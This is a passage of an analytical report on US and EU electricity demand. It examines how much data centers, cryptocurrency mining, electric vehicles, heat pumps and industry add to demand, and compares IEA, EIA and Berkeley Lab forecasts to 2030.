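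Other states fit the pattern. Journyx's *Which States Are Seeing the Fastest Growth in Commercial and Industrial Electricity*, a software company's tabulation of EIA data, compares 2015 with 2025:

- North Dakota's commercial sales rose by 83%, from 6.3 to 11.5 TWh.
- Virginia's rose by 73%.
- Oregon, Nebraska, Nevada and Wyoming each had increases of more than 40%.
- Texas added 37.5 TWh, the most of any state.

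Commercial electricity sales grew in only 30 states over those ten years and did not increase in the other 20, despite economic growth.

The most direct evidence of data centers' role in demand growth comes from Oregon. According to Fortune, their share of the state's electricity use grew from about 3% in 2015 to about 23% in 2025, and consultants working for the state associated them with about 96% of the growth in its electricity sales from 2020 to 2025.

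The increase in Texas is harder to interpret. The state's population and economy have grown quickly and its summers are hot, so some of the 37.5 TWh would have come from new shops, offices and air conditioning anyway. Cryptocurrency miners have also moved there, along with data center companies. North Dakota's increase is easier to interpret because little else there changed on that scale, but it was only about 5 TWh.

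The EIA made the best-known comparison between states with and without data centers. It found that commercial electricity demand rose by a combined 42 TWh, or 10%, from 2019 to 2023 in the ten states where it grew most, and fell by 28 TWh, or 3%, in the other forty. This looks like very strong evidence, since it suggests that commercial demand would have fallen without a few computing hubs.

However, later data revisions have undermined that analysis, the EIA's *Commercial electricity demand grew fastest in states with rapid computing facility growth* (2024). It reported that national commercial sales rose by 14 TWh over the four years, but the agency's current table shows a rise of 47 TWh. The extra 33 TWh is more than the total decline in the forty states, so those states may have had no decline at all, depending on where the revisions fell.

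The design is also flawed because the EIA picked the ten states for their demand growth, so they were bound to look different from the rest. A fairer test would group states by how many data centers they had at the start. Growth was still concentrated in Virginia, Oregon and North Dakota despite both objections, but this supports a narrower conclusion, that data centers clearly drove growth in the states that host many of them. The claim that other commercial demand was falling across most of the country is now doubtful.

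### Cryptocurrency mining

Cryptocurrency miners run warehouses full of specialized computers, so their electricity use is easy to confuse with that of data centers. Berkeley Lab leaves mining out of its data center estimates, but utilities count it in their commercial and industrial sales. Some of the growth in Texas and North Dakota that people attribute to AI therefore comes from mining.

In early 2024 the EIA estimated that cryptocurrency mining used between 0.6% and 2.3% of US electricity. With total US consumption at 4,000 TWh, that is 24 to 92 TWh, or an eighth to half of Berkeley Lab's estimate for all other data centers. The range is wide because miners can move or shut down quickly and few report their electricity use.

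Mining's contribution to demand growth in 2024 and 2025 depends on how much it expanded, and there is no reliable figure for that. If its electricity use grew by 10% a year, it added between 2 and 9 TWh each year. An increase of 2 TWh would hardly be noticeable, but 9 TWh would be a tenth of the growth in national demand and would leave even less room in commercial sales for the IEA's 45 TWh.

### Electric vehicles and heat pumps

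The IEA lists electric vehicles and heat pumps among the causes of US growth but doesn't say how much electricity either one added. The EIA's "transportation" row covers trains and other public transit. Cars charge at homes and businesses, so the residential and commercial rows include their electricity use without showing it separately.

The rough account of 2025 above leaves about 10 TWh of growth for transport and everything else. This is a reasonable upper estimate for electric vehicles, but a shaky one, because the remainder would be over 14 TWh if buildings supplied 75% of growth instead of 80%.

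An estimate based on car sales is lower. Americans bought roughly 1.3 million battery-electric cars in each of the two years. If each car uses about 3,500 kWh a year, a year's sales eventually add about 4.5 TWh to annual demand, and plug-in hybrids, vans and buses add a little more. Electric vehicles therefore probably added 5 to 10 TWh a year, or about 5% to 10% of the growth.

The effect of heat pumps is harder to estimate. Americans buy about four million a year, but many replace older heat pumps, which usually lowers electricity use, and others replace electric resistance heaters, which lowers it a lot. Only heat pumps that replace gas, oil or propane furnaces count as electrification. If one million a year replaced such furnaces and each used 4,000 kWh for heating, they would add 4 TWh. This is a rough guess and could be off by half in either direction.

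The weather makes the effect of heat pumps hard to see in the sales figures. Households used 29 TWh more electricity in the first quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, mainly because it was cold, but a cold winter raises electricity use by more when more homes heat with electricity. In the first quarter of 2026, household sales fell by only 7 TWh, which left them 22 TWh above the first quarter of 2024. An unusually mild winter in 2024, more homes heating with electricity, or both may explain the difference.

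Even on generous assumptions, electric vehicles and heat pumps together added perhaps 15 TWh in 2025, a third of the IEA's figure for data centers.

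## The United States: how much data centers may add by 2030

The IEA expects US electricity demand to grow by 426 TWh between 2025 and 2030, or 1.9% a year. It attributes about half of the increase to data centers, the same share it estimated for growth in 2025. Half would be about 213 TWh, nearly as much as the agency estimates all US data centers used in 2025.

Within the same report, the IEA describes the share as "almost half" in the US chapter, "about 50%" in the demand chapter, "around half" in the summary, and "more than half" in the overview of the Americas.

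| Wording | Assumed share | Data center growth, 2025-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| "Almost half" | 45-49% | 192-209 TWh |
| "Around half", "about 50%" | 48-52% | 204-222 TWh |
| "More than half" | 51-55% | 217-234 TWh |

The gap between 192 and 234 TWh is about one year's growth in US data center use. An earlier projection supports the low end. In April 2025 the IEA expected US data centers to grow from 183 TWh in 2024 to 426 TWh in 2030, an increase of about 243 TWh. (The 426 TWh matches the forecast growth in total US demand only by coincidence.) If data centers added 45 TWh in 2025, about 198 TWh of that increase would remain for the next five years. That is 46% of the forecast growth in total US demand, so "almost half" fits best.

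Growth of 198 to 213 TWh over five years averages 40 to 43 TWh a year, slightly less than the 45 TWh added in 2025, so the IEA is not forecasting faster growth in US data center electricity use. The percentage growth rate would fall from about 25% in 2025 to around 10% in 2030.

### The other half of the growth

In the IEA's forecast, US electricity demand would grow by about 1% a year through 2030 even if data centers used no more electricity than in 2025. The agency expects this growth to come from air conditioning, heat pumps, electric vehicles and industry.

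Recent trends allow a rough split. Electric vehicles probably add 5 to 10 TWh a year, or 25 to 50 TWh by 2030. Industrial purchases grew by about 7 TWh a year from 2022 to 2025, and at that pace would add another 37 TWh. That leaves 126 to 151 TWh for homes, shops and offices, or 25 to 30 TWh a year.

This is a lot compared with recent growth. Buildings other than data centers added about 27 TWh in 2025, partly because of a cold winter, and household sales rose by only 6 TWh in the three years to 2025. Industry could provide some of the increase. Spending on factory construction in early 2025 was more than double its level three years earlier, according to the IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2025* (2025), and those factories will use electricity once they open. But Congress has ended the federal tax credits for electric cars and home heat pumps. This half of the forecast depends on a bigger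 change from recent trends than the data center half, though it gets much less attention.

### How the IEA projects data center use

The IEA uses Berkeley Lab's method, which multiplies the amount of equipment in service by its average power draw and then by PUE to include cooling and other overhead. The IEA starts from worldwide shipments, using market research firms' forecasts for future years, and assigns the equipment to regions mainly with its data supplier's regional breakdown of the market.

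The IEA calculates a server's average power draw from how hard it works:

average power = idle power + utilization × (maximum power − idle power)

Suppose a server with eight AI chips draws 8 kW at full load and 2 kW when idle. At 50% utilization it averages 5 kW and uses 43,800 kWh a year. With a PUE of 1.2, the total is 52,560 kWh, and a million such servers would use 52.6 TWh. If the same servers ran at 60% utilization, they would use 58.9 TWh, or 12% more.

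For the United States, the IEA's central projection, which it calls the Base Case, gives these results:

| US data centers, Base Case | 2024 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity, including cooling | 42 GW | 100 GW |
| Average load as a share of capacity | 50% | 49% |
| PUE | 1.32 | 1.23 |
| Electricity use | 183 TWh | 426 TWh |

The IEA's projection assumes that capacity more than doubles while average load, as a share of capacity, barely changes. If the 100 GW of data centers ran at 60% of capacity on average, they would use about 526 TWh, 100 TWh more than the IEA projects. The improvement in PUE has a smaller effect, about 30 TWh in 2030.

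The shipment forecasts the IEA used in 2025 ended in 2028, so its figures for 2029 and 2030 extend a trend. It also had little choice but to apply US estimates of how servers run to other countries. The agency's *Data centre modelling approach presentation* (2025) calls this kind of modeling the best option of the past two decades, but says AI has widened the gaps in the data.

In April 2026 the IEA (2026) updated its model in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* and left the central projection almost unchanged. Data centers worldwide are still projected to use about 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025. Yearly shipments of accelerators (GPUs and other chips specialized for AI) are projected to grow by a factor of 2.2 over those five years. By 2030 companies would be installing around 20 GW of servers with these chips each year, excluding cooling. The agency considered raising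 the projection because investment was booming, but decided that shortages and financing limits offset the boom.

### The range across the IEA's cases

Alongside the Base Case, the IEA published three alternative cases in 2025, with results only for the world as a whole. The table below assumes that the United States keeps its 45% Base Case share of world data center use in 2030, and that all other US demand grows by 228 TWh, the growth that remains in the Base Case after subtracting data centers.

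| Case | World use in 2030, TWh | US use in 2030, TWh | Added in the US from 2025, TWh | Share of US demand growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off (faster AI adoption, fewer bottlenecks) | 1,264 | 569 | 341 | 60% |
| Base Case | 946 | 426 | 198 | 46% |
| High Efficiency (same AI use, better hardware and software) | 792 | 357 | 129 | 36% |
| Headwinds (slower adoption, less investment) | 669 | 301 | 73 | 24% |

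The realistic range for 2030 is probably narrower. In its 2026 update, the IEA judged that bottlenecks had brought the Lift-Off Case closer to the Base Case in the near term, and that strong investment would keep the two lower cases close to the Base Case for longer. The Headwinds figure already looks unlikely, because it would require US data centers to add only 15 TWh a year, a third of what they added in 2025.

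### Other forecasts

The EIA's short-term forecasts end in 2027. In January the agency expected the strongest four-year growth in US electricity use since 2000, as BIC Magazine's *EIA forecasts strongest four-year growth in US electricity* (2026) reported. It expected commercial sales to rise by 2.4% in 2026 and 4.3% in 2027, largely because of big computing facilities, according to the American Public Power Association. Applied to 2025 sales, those rates add about 36 TWh in 2026 and 66 TWh in 2027, together 60% of the growth in total use the EIA expected over the two years. Data centers' share would be somewhat lower.

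In July the EIA forecast total U.S. electricity use of 4,269 TWh in 2026 and 4,399 TWh in 2027, according to Reuters' *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026). In November the EIA expected power plants to generate 2.7% more in 2026 and 1.2% more in 2027.

| Forecaster and date | What it covers | Period | Growth, TWh | Per year, TWh | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, February 2026 | All demand | 2025-2030 | 426 | 85 | Data centers supply about half |
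| EIA, January 2026 | All use | 2025-2027 | about 170 | 85 | Large computing centers lead growth |
| EIA, July 2026 | All use | 2025-2027 | 204 | 102 | Data centers, plus electric heating and transport |
| EIA, November 2026 | Power sector generation | 2025-2027 | about 170 | 85 | Milder summer in 2027 |
| IEA, April 2025 | Data centers | 2024-2030 | about 240 | 40 | Industry forecasts of server shipments |
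| Berkeley Lab, December 2024 | Data centers | 2023-2028 | 149-404 | 30-81 | Every uncertain input low, or every one high |
| Berkeley Lab, June 2026 | Data centers | 2024-2028 | about 275 | 70 | Central estimate, about 25% growth a year |

The EIA's January and November forecasts give very different growth rates for each year but nearly the same growth over the two years combined. Both also match the IEA's pace for the rest of the decade. This match is partly coincidental, because generation and use are different quantities and a hot summer raised the figure for 2026.

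The EIA also modeled faster data center growth in a high-demand scenario, which raised its demand growth rates for 2026 and 2027 by half in regions with many data centers and by one percentage point elsewhere. One percent of US demand is about 42 TWh, as much as the IEA expects all US data centers to add to demand in a year.

The most important disagreement is between the IEA and Berkeley Lab. Growth of 25% a year from 192 TWh in 2024 would raise US data centers' electricity use to roughly 470 TWh in 2028, more than the IEA expects in 2030. The two organizations use broadly the same method, so the difference must come from the inputs. Berkeley Lab counts all custom AI chips as if they were in the United States, whereas the IEA spreads the world's equipment across regions. This could make Berkeley Lab's figure too high, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

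### From gigawatts requested to terawatt-hours used

Grid operators plan for peak demand, measured in gigawatts, and their figures can sound far more dramatic than the forecasts above. According to the IEA, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets grid reliability standards, reported that winter demand was growing at its fastest rate in recent years, especially where companies are building data centers.

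Requests for new connections have grown faster still. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, had requests for 63 GW from large users in December 2024, about three-quarters of them data centers. The IEA reports that the total reached 130 GW four months later and passed 230 GW by January 2026, more than twice the state's record demand of 85 GW.

If 230 GW ran at full power all year, they would use about 2,015 TWh, nearly half of all US electricity. Nobody expects that. A more realistic conversion needs three further assumptions:

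TWh used = GW requested × share built × share of the connection equipped × average load × 8.76

The third term is there because developers often request a larger connection than they need at first and fill the building with servers over several years. If companies build 10% of the requested capacity by 2030, equip 80% of that and run it at an average load of 50%, the result is 81 TWh. The 50% load is close to the IEA's figure for US data centers, and the other two percentages are illustrations.

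| Share of the 230 GW built by 2030 | Average load of 50% | Average load of 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 TWh | 60 TWh |
| 10% | 81 TWh | 121 TWh |
| 20% | 161 TWh | 242 TWh |

The results differ by a factor of six, and nearly all of the assumptions behind them are defensible. The highest, for Texas alone, is more than the IEA expects data centers to add in the entire country.

At the IEA's average load of 49%, an increase of 213 TWh requires about 50 GW of equipped capacity, or 10 GW a year. The 50 GW total is a little over a fifth of what companies have asked for in Texas.

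### Why the forecasts could be too high

Many connection requests will never lead to a building. A developer can apply to several utilities for a single project, then build wherever the first connection comes through. Utilities that add up the requests will overestimate demand, and slower processing gives developers more reason to file extra ones. This problem mainly affects forecasts that use the connection queues. The IEA counts servers, so duplicate requests don't inflate its estimate.

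Shortages affect the IEA's forecast more directly. AI chips need large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, and manufacturers can't make enough of it. Memory prices rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. A new chip factory takes about two years to start production, so the shortage could last at least until late 2027. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that, until then, memory production can support at most 25 GW of AI servers a year worldwide.

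The agency considers that limit broadly in line with its Base Case. The memory shortage therefore makes a much higher outcome unlikely before 2028, but gives little reason to doubt the forecast.

Electrical equipment is also scarce. Buyers wait two to three years for a transformer and about five for a gas turbine, and a grid connection can take five to ten years in many places. In 2025 the IEA estimated that such problems put around 20% of the data center capacity due by 2030 at risk of delay. If a fifth of the planned US additions were delayed past 2030, data centers there would use about 50 TWh less in 2030. Local opposition also blocked or delayed 20 US projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025.

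Data center growth also depends on financing. The IEA's projection implies $3.9 trillion of investment in data centers worldwide between 2026 and 2030. The largest technology companies used to pay for their data centers with the cash their businesses generated, but their planned spending for 2026 will use almost all of it, and AI companies borrowed around $200 billion in 2025. If investors lose confidence that AI will earn enough to repay them, construction could slow long before the chip or turbine shortages end.

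Efficiency gains could also exceed expectations. Google reported that the energy needed for a typical text request to its Gemini model fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025, to 0.24 watt-hours. The IEA calculated that ten billion text requests a day, even at one watt-hour each, would use about 3.6 TWh a year, less than 1% of global data center use. Most of the planned capacity must therefore be for other uses, such as training models, generating video or running AI agents that carry out long tasks. AI companies have not disclosed how they expect to divide the capacity among these uses, so outsiders can't easily judge whether they will need it all.

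Forecasters have badly overestimated computing's electricity use before. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills argued in Forbes that the internet already used about 8% of US electricity and that the digital economy could use half of it within a decade. Researchers at Berkeley Lab then counted the equipment and found that computers, office machines and networks together used only about 3%. Data centers did not reach 4.4% of US electricity use until 2023.

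Huber and Mills started from an estimate of electricity use at the time that was far too high. Today's forecasters are much less likely to repeat that mistake, because independent estimates of recent data center use roughly agree and utility sales in Virginia and Oregon show the growth directly. They could still make the other mistake of assuming that rapid growth will continue after efficiency catches up.

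### Why the forecasts could be too low

Companies are spending much faster than the IEA's steady path for the United States would suggest. The largest cloud companies and their newer rivals announced $715 billion in capital spending for 2026, 75% more than in 2025. The capacity of data centers designed specifically for AI more than tripled in 18 months, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, and AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity in 2025 than the year before. The main AI companies reported that their active users tripled and their revenue grew fivefold over the past year.

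AI use is also shifting toward tasks that need more energy. The IEA notes that generating a video or having an agent complete a job can take hundreds or thousands of times as much electricity as answering a simple text question. An agent can also keep working while its user is asleep, so people's screen time no longer limits demand. This weakens the argument from efficiency, because companies can run a task much more often when it costs less.

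There is also a tension between the IEA's US and worldwide figures. US data centers accounted for about 45 TWh, or 64%, of the 70 TWh increase in data centers' electricity use worldwide in 2025. The agency expects the worldwide increase to average 93 TWh a year through 2030, but its US figures imply no acceleration, so the US share would fall to between 43% and 46%. That could happen, since China and other countries are building data centers quickly. If the United States kept its 2025 share, its data centers would add about 300 TWh by 2030, not 213 TWh. However, the 45 TWh is an estimate, and a single year is weak evidence of a trend.

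Electricity sales in the first half of 2026 are consistent with the IEA's forecast or slightly faster growth. Commercial customers bought 24 TWh more than in the first half of 2025. The IEA's forecast implies that data centers alone would add 20 to 22 TWh over that period, which leaves little growth for other commercial customers.

Developers are also planning gas plants at data center sites to avoid slow grid connections. The IEA estimates that these plants could have a capacity of 15 to 27 GW by 2030, mostly in the United States. They have to be 30% to 70% larger than the demand they serve to supply it reliably, so they would run well below full power. At an average of half their capacity, they would generate 66 to 118 TWh a year. By early 2026, developers had started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the US projects. The turbine shortage affects on-site plants as well.

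If many data centers generate their own power on site, utility sales will understate how fast their electricity use is growing, whether or not the on-site plants raise total demand.

The IEA sees most of the potential for higher data center demand after 2030, when manufacturers will have had time to expand. But the evidence suggests data centers may add somewhat more than 213 TWh by 2030, because the forecast assumes no acceleration while chip shipments more than double. The evidence also suggests that demand from the rest of the economy may grow less than forecast. These two errors could cancel out, so that total US demand grows about as the IEA expects but data centers account for well over half of the increase.

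### How earlier forecasts turned out

The IEA has published several recent forecasts of US demand that actual figures can now test.

| Forecast issued | Growth expected | Growth reported or now expected |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 1% a year, 2024-2026 | 2.8% in 2024, 2.1% in 2025, close to 2% in 2026 |
| February 2025 | 2.1% in 2025, 1.9% in 2026 | 2.1% in 2025, close to 2% in 2026 |
| July 2025 | 2.3% in 2025, 2.2% in 2026 | 2.1% in 2025, close to 2% in 2026 |

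The IEA's early 2024 forecast of 1% growth a year, cited in Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Global Electric Use to Rise Sharply over Next Three Years*, was much too low. At that rate, US demand would have reached about 4,150 TWh in 2026, about 165 TWh less than the IEA now expects. Part of the error came from hot and cold weather and the rebound from a weak 2023. A year later, the IEA doubled its forecast to 2% a year, which has been close so far.

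The IEA's July 2025 forecast of US demand growth for that year was slightly too high. Demand had grown by 2.7% in the first half, and the agency expected growth to slow somewhat, but it slowed more than expected. The error was only about 8 TWh, much less than the IEA's later revision of its 2024 figure. Another revision could show that the forecast was not too high, since the EIA's newer data suggest that growth in 2025 was closer to 2.5%.

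The IEA's July estimate of close to 2% growth in 2026 is consistent with sales through August. This is weak evidence about 2030, because forecasts for the year ahead mostly depend on the weather and the economy. The data center projection has been tested only against 2025, when data centers' electricity use grew by 17% worldwide, which the agency describes as in line with its projections. But its estimates imply that use in the United States grew by 25% that year, well above the 15% a year that the Base Case requires between 2024 and 2030.

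## The European Union: electrification, weather and industrial recovery

EU electricity demand has grown for two years in a row, but in 2025 it was still about 4% below its 2021 level, while US demand was at a record high. According to *European electricity consumption remained stable in 2025 after bouncing back in 2024*, a review by the French grid operator RTE, EU consumption in 2025 was also 3.4% below its 2015-2019 average.

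| EU electricity demand | TWh | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 2,590 | |
| 2022 | about 2,510 | -3.0% |
| 2023 | 2,430 | -3.2% |
| 2024 | 2,469 | +1.6% |
| 2025 | 2,492 | +0.9% |
| 2026 (July forecast) | about 2,540 | +2% |
| 2030 (February forecast) | 2,787 | +2.3% a year from 2025 |

The IEA's annex starts in 2023, so the figures for 2021 and 2022 come from working backward with RTE's growth rates. They could be off by about 10 TWh.

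Demand fell by about 160 TWh between 2021 and 2023, mostly in industry. Industry uses a little over a third of the EU's electricity, so its two consecutive declines of 6% come to roughly 110 TWh. According to Enerdata's *Power demand trends*, European households also cut their use by 37 TWh over those two years, more than the 22 TWh they had added since 2010.

### When demand will regain its 2021 level

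In its previous annual report, the IEA expected EU demand to return to the 2021 level in 2027, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *IEA renewables to cover almost all electricity demand growth through 2027*. In *Electricity 2026*, it expects this no earlier than 2028.

That date implies that much of the forecast growth would come after 2027. If demand grew by a steady 2.3% a year from 2025, it would pass 2,590 TWh during 2027. For the recovery to take until 2028, growth must average less than about 1.9% a year in 2026 and 2027. To meet the forecast, demand must then grow by at least 2.5% a year, or about 66 TWh, from 2028 to 2030, compared with the 23 TWh the EU added in 2025.

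Other organizations report a larger gap. S&P Global, a market data company, put European demand in 2025 at about 5% below 2021. Eurelectric, the electricity industry's association, put EU use at roughly 7% below, according to Serbia Energy's *EU solar surges in 2025* (2026). Rooftop solar probably explains part of the difference, because the IEA counts the electricity that homes and businesses generate and use themselves, which grid data can miss.

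With 7% to make up, demand would return to its 2021 level only in 2029 if it grew by 2.3% a year. S&P Global nonetheless expected a full recovery in 2027, although it forecast growth of only 1.5% in core markets in 2026. Unless other markets grew much faster, demand would have to rise by nearly 4% in 2027, which looks optimistic.

### What added to demand in 2025

EU electricity demand grew by 0.9% in 2025, or about 23 TWh. The IEA estimates that it would have grown by about 0.6% if the weather had matched 2024. That is about 15 TWh, so weather accounted for about 8 TWh, or a third of the growth. A colder winter increased heating in most of the EU, though not in the north. Hotter weather raised air conditioning use in Spain, France and some other countries by more than use fell elsewhere.

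The 2024 leap day lowered growth in 2025 by about as much as the weather raised it, so underlying growth was close to the headline figure of 0.9%. The EU uses about 7 TWh on an average day. RTE, whose growth rates are slightly lower than the IEA's, calculates that without the leap day, consumption would have grown by 1.2% in 2024 and 1.0% in 2025, rather than 1.5% and 0.7%. The leap day therefore accounts for most of the apparent slowdown between the two years.

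The IEA charts how much heat pumps, electric vehicles, air conditioners and data centers each added to electricity demand in 2025 but doesn't give the figures. Sales data allow rough estimates.

A battery-electric car's yearly electricity use is the distance it travels multiplied by its consumption:

12,000 km × 0.2 kWh per km = 2,400 kWh

Both inputs are typical European values, and the second includes charging losses. The result is about two-thirds of the figure for an American car, which is usually larger and travels farther.

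Battery-electric cars accounted for just over 17% of new registrations in the EU in 2025, up from less than 14% in 2024, according to the IEA. That is nearly 1.9 million cars in a market of about 10.8 million, 30% more than the year before. Registrations of plug-in hybrids rose by about 33%, to roughly one million. The increase coincided with tighter EU limits on carbon dioxide emissions from new cars, although the EU also let manufacturers average their emissions over 2025-2027.

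The battery-electric cars registered in 2025 would use about 4.5 TWh in a full year of driving. Plug-in hybrids would add about 1 TWh if each used half as much electricity as a battery-electric car. Because cars are registered throughout the year, the increase in electricity use in 2025 reflects sales in both 2024 and 2025, and the combined increase was probably closer to 5 TWh.

For a heat pump, the calculation starts from how much heat the home needs and divides it by the units of heat the machine delivers per unit of electricity:

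12,000 kWh of heat ÷ 3 = 4,000 kWh of electricity

A small, well-insulated home might need half as much heat, and so only 2,000 kWh of electricity. Heat pump sales rose an average of 9% in 13 European countries in the first half of 2025, according to the IEA, but remained below their 2022 record. At roughly two million sales a year in the EU, heat pumps would add 4 to 8 TWh annually if every one replaced a boiler. Many don't, which is also true in the United States, so 4 TWh is a more reasonable guess.

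Data centers probably added around 5 TWh to EU electricity demand in 2025. In *Energy and AI*, the IEA projected that data centers across Europe, including the United Kingdom, would use over 45 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024, an average increase of nearly 8 TWh a year. The EU's share would be smaller, and growth was probably below that average in the first years. A much larger figure is unlikely because data centers in all countries outside the United States, including China, added only about 25 TWh in 2025.

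| Change in EU demand, 2025 | TWh | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | +8 | IEA estimate |
| One day fewer than in 2024 | -7 | Average daily use |
| Electric vehicles | +5 | Sales × use per car |
| Heat pumps | +4 | Sales × use per heat pump, less replacements |
| Data centers | +5 | IEA projection for Europe, scaled down |
| Industry | about 0 | IEA estimate |
| More air conditioners, other buildings and everything else | +8 | Remainder |
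| Total | +23 | IEA |

Any of the three estimates in the middle of the table could be wrong by a couple of terawatt-hours, which would change the remainder. The remainder also combines increases and savings. For example, more shops and offices installed air conditioning, while others switched to LED lighting. Still, electrification (vehicles and heat pumps) probably added nearly twice as much demand as data centers did, the reverse of the US pattern.

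This helps explain why analysts disagree about whether electrification has had any effect yet. RTE describes its effects on EU consumption as "hardly visible", while *The state of the European power transition 2040*, from the financial data company LSEG, refers to "visible electrification-driven growth". The 9 TWh increase is less than 0.4% of demand, so a cold winter or a leap day can hide it.

RTE tests the effect of heat pumps more directly, by measuring how much electricity use rises with each degree of cold. If heat pumps were adding much to winter demand, this response would have grown. In the five countries with the highest consumption, it has stayed almost constant over the past ten years. According to RTE, this is because most heat pumps have gone into new, well-insulated buildings, which need little heat. Heat pumps should add more to winter demand when owners of older homes install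 them.

Electricity's share of energy use has also risen slowly. The German think tank Agora Energiewende finds the share largely unchanged in buildings, industry and transport. According to RTE, it has risen three percentage points in the EU since 2015 and seven in Denmark.

### Germany, Spain and Poland

National growth rates in 2025 varied widely. The table gives the IEA's figures.

| Country | Growth in 2025 | Expected yearly growth, 2026-2030 |
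|---|---|---|
| Germany | around 0.5% | over 2.5% |
| France | about 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Italy | roughly flat | about 2% |
| Spain | just over 3% | just under 2% |
| Poland | over 3% | 2.1% |
| Denmark | about 4% | 3.6% |

Germany, the EU's largest economy, is a good example of why total demand has barely moved. According to RTE, its industrial production kept falling during 2025 and rose only in the fourth quarter. RTE attributes the decline to electricity prices that are high by international standards. The shrinking industrial base therefore counteracted growth in electricity use from electric vehicles and heat pumps.

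Spain's electricity use rose by about 7.5 TWh, or 3%. That was roughly a third of the EU's increase, although Spain uses only about a tenth of the EU's electricity. The IEA attributes the rise to new industrial activity, tourism and the electrification of heating and transport. RTE gives more weight to the weather. Spain had its hottest June on record, and consumption that month was 2.4 TWh higher than a year earlier. A cold, wet March also increased heating. Without the June increase, Spanish growth would have been about 2%, well above the 0.4% average of the past decade. Both explanations are probably right, but forecasters shouldn't treat 3% growth as normal for Spain, and the IEA does not assume it will continue.

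In Greece, by contrast, electricity consumption fell by 6% in 2025, and by 13% from June to August, because the summer of 2024 had been the hottest on record.

Poland's demand growth looks more durable. The IEA attributes it to electrification and a continuing economic recovery, and expects it to slow to 2.1% a year, which would still be triple the 2018-2025 average. The evidence of electrification is strongest in Denmark, where demand rose by about 6% in 2024 and 4% in 2025, and RTE found electricity's share of energy use rising in every sector. Electric cars, heat pumps, data centers and the fastest industrial growth in the EU all contributed.

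Demand was much weaker in the large economies. Combined demand in Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Great Britain was down 5 TWh in the first nine months of 2025, which left it barely above its 2023 low, according to S&P Global (2025). The EU total could still rise because of smaller countries, the last three months of the year and rooftop solar.

The IEA's forecast for 2030 reverses this pattern, with demand growth slowing in Spain and Poland and accelerating sharply in Germany and Italy. Germany, which matters most, used 325 TWh in the first eight months of 2025, equivalent to about 490 TWh a year. Growth of 2.5% a year would add about 64 TWh by 2030, more than a fifth of the increase the IEA expects for the whole EU. At its 2025 growth rate, Germany would add only 12 TWh.

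National planners' scenarios vary even more. RTE cites one from the German network regulator in which consumption rises by almost 80% in ten years, or about 6% a year. RTE's own projections for France range from 0.9% to 2.5% a year through 2030, so the IEA's 2.0% is in the upper half of that range.

### What the IEA expects by 2030

The IEA's demand chapter attributes about 50 TWh of the 295 TWh of growth forecast for 2025-2030 to industry and more than 100 TWh to transport. It describes buildings as the largest contributor, with transport close behind, so buildings would add roughly 125 to 145 TWh.

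Data centers are part of that last figure. The IEA calls their contribution "sizeable" but says that cooling, heat pumps and the rest of the commercial sector will account for most of the growth in buildings, so data centers must add less than half, or at most about 70 TWh. The 45 TWh projection in *Energy and AI* implies much less, perhaps 35 to 40 TWh for EU data centers between 2025 and 2030 after subtracting growth in 2025 and in countries outside the EU. That would be about an eighth of the growth in EU demand, compared with about half in the United States. Both figures come from the IEA, so neither is an independent check on the other. The share also varies widely between countries, and in Ireland data centers led the growth.

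### Checking the forecast for cars and heat pumps

An increase of more than 100 TWh from transport would be hard to achieve. If each battery-electric car uses 2,400 kWh a year, it would take about 42 million more of them, which is nearly four years of new car sales in the EU.

If the battery-electric share of new cars rose in equal steps from 17% in 2025 to 50% in 2030, Europeans would buy about 20 million battery-electric cars over the five years, and these would use 48 TWh a year. Five million plug-in hybrids would bring the total to about 54 TWh. If each car used 25% more electricity than assumed, the total would be 67 TWh. Electricity demand would rise by less than this, because some buyers would be replacing older electric cars.

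Vans, buses, trains and trucks would have to account for the remaining 35 to 45 TWh or more. A long-distance electric truck can use 100,000 kWh a year, as much as 40 cars, so 200,000 of them would add 20 TWh. But haulage companies have only just begun to buy them.

A forecast from the energy consultancy Energy Aspects, *EU electrification plan won't lift power demand yet* (2026), is also lower. It covers six EU markets, including Germany, France, Italy and Spain, and expects electric vehicles there to use 66.8 TWh, up from around 27 TWh in 2026. The consultancy doesn't give a date for the higher figure, but its other forecasts run to 2030. If this one does too, the increase is about 40 TWh in four years. The six countries have around two-thirds of the EU's population, so the whole EU might add 70 to 75 TWh over five years. The wording could also mean that vehicles add 66.8 TWh to current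 use, in which case the EU-wide increase would be about 100 TWh, in line with the IEA.

The forecast for heat pumps is easier to accept. Energy Aspects expects the number of home heat pumps in its six markets to rise from 9.9 million in 2025 to 20 million in 2030. At 2,000 to 4,000 kWh a year each, the additional 10 million would use 20 to 40 TWh. Scaling by population gives 30 to 60 TWh for the EU, probably toward the low end because many French homes already heat with electricity. If data centers add 35 to 40 TWh, the IEA's figure for buildings leaves 85 to 110 TWh for everything else, and heat pumps could account for a third or more of that. But those six countries alone would have to install about two million heat pumps a year, not counting replacements.

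Whether households buy heat pumps depends largely on the price of electricity relative to gas. A heat pump that delivers three units of heat per unit of electricity costs less to run than a gas boiler if the price of electricity is less than about three times the price of gas. But it costs more to install, so the ratio has to be well below three before the savings cover the difference. The European Commission's Electrification Action Plan of July 2026 sets a maximum ratio of 2.5 for households. In 2025, the ratio was above that in Belgium, Germany and Spain.

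The plan also aims to raise electricity's share of final energy use from around 23% to 46% by 2040. Energy Aspects expects the plan to have little effect before 2030, because negotiations over the legislation will continue well into 2027 and member states will then need time to apply it. Its heat pump forecast already equals 86% of the plan's combined target for the markets included in the forecast.

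### How much depends on industry

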